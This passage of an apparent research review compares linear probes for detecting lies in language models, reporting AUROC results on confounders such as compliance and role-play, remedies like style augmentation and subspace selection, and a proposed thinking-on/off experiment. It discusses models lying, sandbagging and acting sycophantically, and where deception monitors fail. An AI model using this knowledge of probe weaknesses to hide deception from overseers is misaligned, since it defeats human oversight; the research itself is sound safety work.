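The second is a character's belief. The system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora's belief.

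The third is compliance with instructions. The prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the probe scores two replies to "What is 7+6?", a correct one in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the basic test, the true answers follow a neutral prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In a stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt. An AUROC below 0.5 in the table means the probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

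| AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo probe, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
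| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confounder tests on this model, and all but one scored below chance on compliance. The exception was built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" and scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on the character's belief.

The strict character test uses text that the model wouldn't have written under that prompt, which could by itself disrupt a probe. But when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the neutral prompt, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991, so unexpected text alone doesn't explain its score of 0.328 on the strict test.

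Whether some of these count as failures depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe the answer. A probe for the intention to deceive could reasonably treat a model faithfully playing a flat-earther as sincere. This reasoning doesn't apply to the brackets, where the model isn't playing a character.

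### Training data that breaks the link

The new probe in the table is also a plain logistic regression. It was trained on simple true and false statements and on yes-or-no questions with a system prompt such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes. The researchers put each answer into the model's turn and labelled it by whether it was factually correct. The obedient answer is always the false one, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get these examples wrong.

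Two changes account for most of the improvement over the original probe for statements. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised AUROC on the characters from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the new questions raised it to about 0.98 and raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the training data targeted that confounder. The result on the characters is better evidence because none of them appeared in training.

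The probe scored at least 0.900 on the characters in each of three models, but there are probably other confounders. On Gemma-4-31B, Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

This remedy assumes that some direction separates true from false answers whatever the model's instructions are. Such a direction could be more useful when the mode changes, because reasoning may lead a model to tell the truth even when the prompt pushes it to lie. Most of the earlier probes rank true and false answers the wrong way round when telling the truth means disobeying the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues didn't test whether their remedy helps when a model reasons first, because all their data consists of short answers without reasoning.

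### Varying the style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines a more superficial confounder, the style of the text. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain text but did much worse when the style changed. An online summary by Paper Notes lists eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. It reports an average AUROC across them of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

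Training on plain text plus four of the styles raised the average on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983, so the larger model's activations already contained the signal. When the training set includes several styles, a feature that predicts the label in only one of them lowers the probe's accuracy in the others, and logistic regression shifts weight to features that work in all of them. There seem to be many such features. The single direction of greatest variation gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal.

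But the style-augmented probe may still detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In the main data, the label comes from a system prompt that tells the model to be honest or to lie, and adding styles doesn't change that. Paper Notes reports that 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not be deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. If so, a probe that separates the two classes almost perfectly must be detecting the instruction in many of those cases, not a false answer.

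The method assumes that what stays stable across a few styles will also stay stable in a new one. A developer could add reasoning traces to the training set as another style, but the paper's tests varied only the style of chat.

### Restricting the probe to a few directions

Another way to keep a probe from learning the wrong things is to limit its input. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training activations vary most. The developer keeps a few of these directions and trains the probe only on each activation's position along them, so the probe can't respond to anything outside them.

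Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play lies, kept the top 100 components, and looked for a subset that worked on other kinds of deception. They got an upper estimate of how well this could work by adding one component at a time, choosing each by how much it helped on labelled examples of the new kind. This search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

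That search requires labels from the new setting, so they also tried choosing components from the role-play data alone. A language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed, and rated how well the component was likely to generalise. Nineteen components got the highest rating in both runs.

| AUROC of probes | Concealed insider trading | Sandbagging |
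|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

In the third row, a probe that learned its weights entirely from role-play could nearly match one trained on the new kind of lie, provided the components were selected for it. When the language model chose the components, the probe closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. On a third test set, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room to improve.

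Simpler rules for choosing components did badly. Keeping the components with the most variance didn't help on the two harder sets, and keeping those the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as using the full activations. The components the probe relied on most were evidently the ones that didn't generalise.

Yoo and Skapars tested one chat model and never changed its mode. Their method assumes that some components keep their relation to deception when the setting changes. The probe uses only the leading chat components, so it would ignore movement in directions that hardly vary within chat. That might help it carry over to reasoning mode if reasoning moves activations mainly in those directions, but the probe would also miss any sign of deception that exists only in reasoning mode.

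### Coordinates built from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took their directions from role-played answers, separate from the data used to train the probe. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer ten questions about disclosure as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They used a default assistant as a reference point. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, then applied principal component analysis to these vectors to get the coordinates. The first component alone separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. The researchers then represented each answer in an ordinary dataset by its position on the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers.

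They did the same for sycophancy, and used five datasets for each behaviour. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, and improved most where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on, which is expected because the method discards nearly all of the activation. Using one set of coordinates for both behaviours also helped many probes transfer from one behaviour to the other. Results on an 8-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

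This approach assumes that a model lies by adopting a deceptive character and that it represents that character the same way wherever the lie occurs. This conflicts with the aim of von Klinski and colleagues, who wanted a probe to detect false statements regardless of the character. A probe in persona coordinates might flag a model that is playing a spin doctor but telling the truth. Mahadik and Skapars worked only with chat and averaged over all output tokens, which would dilute a brief signal in a long reasoning trace.

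### One probe for each kind of lie

All the remedies so far look for something that different lies have in common. The alternative is to train a separate probe for each kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, layer and token choice. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other choice explained more than 3%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure.

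Across ten test sets, the standard instruction pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a few held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set gave 0.797, but that figure is too optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose. They also wrote new test sets for each of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12.

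In one example that fits the compliance problem, a system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not.

This approach assumes much less about which directions are stable, since each probe only has to work for one kind of lie, but the developer has to know which kinds to expect. Natarajan and colleagues tested conversations and question answering, and say it is unclear whether the probes would work for agents that plan over several steps. They didn't compare thinking on with thinking off. In principle, a developer could treat lies told after reasoning as one more kind and train a probe for them, but would need to collect labelled examples.

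### Probes trained on reasoning also fail on new data

Training a probe on reasoning traces avoids the change of mode, but the probe can still fail when the questions change. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to measure this, mostly from traces by Qwen3-32B. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data and kept it fixed when testing on new kinds of questions. Their main score multiplies the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases correctly left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.25 and flagging everything scores 0.

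Results differed greatly between tasks:

- To predict whether the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers trained probes on varied non-mathematical questions and tested them on mathematical puzzles. Every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90.
- In the sycophancy task, a probe has to tell whether the model agreed with the user only because the user had stated an opinion. Linear probes scored 0.809 on moral dilemmas, the kind of question they had trained on, and fell to about chance on questions about sarcasm.
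- In another task, a probe reads a trace and predicts whether it will make the model report more or less confidence than usual. On new questions, an attention probe still had an AUROC of about 0.6, but its main score was close to zero.

In the last case, the probe still ranked examples weakly, but its threshold had become useless. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that thresholds also explain much of the drop on the sycophancy task, because AUROC fell less than the main score.

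They also found a confounder inside the traces. Models that gave in to the user had usually been less certain of their answer during the reasoning. A baseline that used only this uncertainty, measured by interrupting the trace and forcing an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the new questions. A sycophancy probe could therefore do well just by detecting this uncertainty.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the ICML 2026 paper on the same tasks, concludes that results on familiar data often reflect such shortcuts and that no method is best in all cases. None of the tasks applies a chat-trained probe to a reasoning trace, but they provide a useful benchmark because a chat probe that loses 0.1 of AUROC on traces may be doing no worse than a reasoning probe on unfamiliar questions.

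### A controlled two-by-two test

The missing experiment is to train two probes on the same model and questions, one with thinking off and the other with thinking on, and then test each probe in both modes. Qwen3-32B would be a good choice of model, and the questions could cover the censored topics on which it gives false answers about equally often in both modes.

The first step is to establish what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under a neutral prompt and kept only the questions that the model consistently got right. In this experiment, the model would have to pass that check in both modes. Reasoning can correct a mistaken belief, so an honest mistake in chat would otherwise count as a lie. On censored topics, the model may lie even under a neutral prompt, so the researchers would need another check, such as asking for the same fact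 indirectly.

Next, they would sample many answers to each question in each mode and keep the questions that produce both lies and honest answers under the same prompt. This takes a lot of sampling and favours questions that the model answers honestly only some of the time, but neither the question nor the prompt then reveals the label.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* illustrates why the data has to be balanced before training. Its probes sorted three kinds of reasoning task with 100% accuracy, then fell to chance after the researchers removed the effects of dataset, number of options and answer length from the activations. But each kind of task came from its own dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset also removed any real difference between the kinds of reasoning. Using equal numbers of lies and honest answers for every question and mode keeps honesty from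 overlapping with either one, so there is no overlap to remove later.

Within each mode, lies and honest responses should have answers of similar length and, in reasoning mode, traces of similar length. Ivanova and colleagues did this by balancing the classes within 500-token bands. Lengths can't match between modes, because a trace adds thousands of tokens. A third condition could separate the effect of those tokens from the effect of reasoning about the question, by filling the reasoning block with a trace of about the same length from an unrelated question. If the chat probe fails there too, a long and unfamiliar context is enough to make it fail.

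Wang and colleagues found that reasoning leaks into Qwen3's direct answers, so researchers should use short answer formats and put any answer that contains reasoning in a separate group.

Both probes should read the same layer and the same token, have equally large training sets, and be tested on questions that neither was trained on. The token that ends the model's turn is a good choice because it exists in both modes. The performance of the probe trained with thinking on is then the ceiling for a linear probe in that mode. The hypothetical figures below show why this ceiling is essential.

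| AUROC | If lies are harder to detect after reasoning | If the direction has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat probe, thinking off | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chat probe, thinking on | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning probe, thinking on | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Probe trained on both modes, thinking on | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The chat probe loses 0.15 in both columns. A new probe recovers 0.02 of that loss in the first column and 0.14 in the second, so training on both modes would help only in the second case.

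Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, all independent, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.85 is about ±0.04. With 1,000 of each, it is about ±0.02. Several answers to one question aren't independent, so the number of questions matters more than the number of answers.

The same data can test whether a probe's detection threshold carries over from chat to reasoning mode. The researchers would set the threshold to flag 1% of honest chat answers, then measure the false-positive rate and recall with thinking on. They would then reset the threshold using separate honest answers from reasoning mode and measure both again.

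Most of the remedies above would fit into this design as extra chat-trained probes. The decorrelated questions and the extra styles need new training text, while choosing components needs only the chat activations already recorded. Scoring the trace would require a second set of labels.
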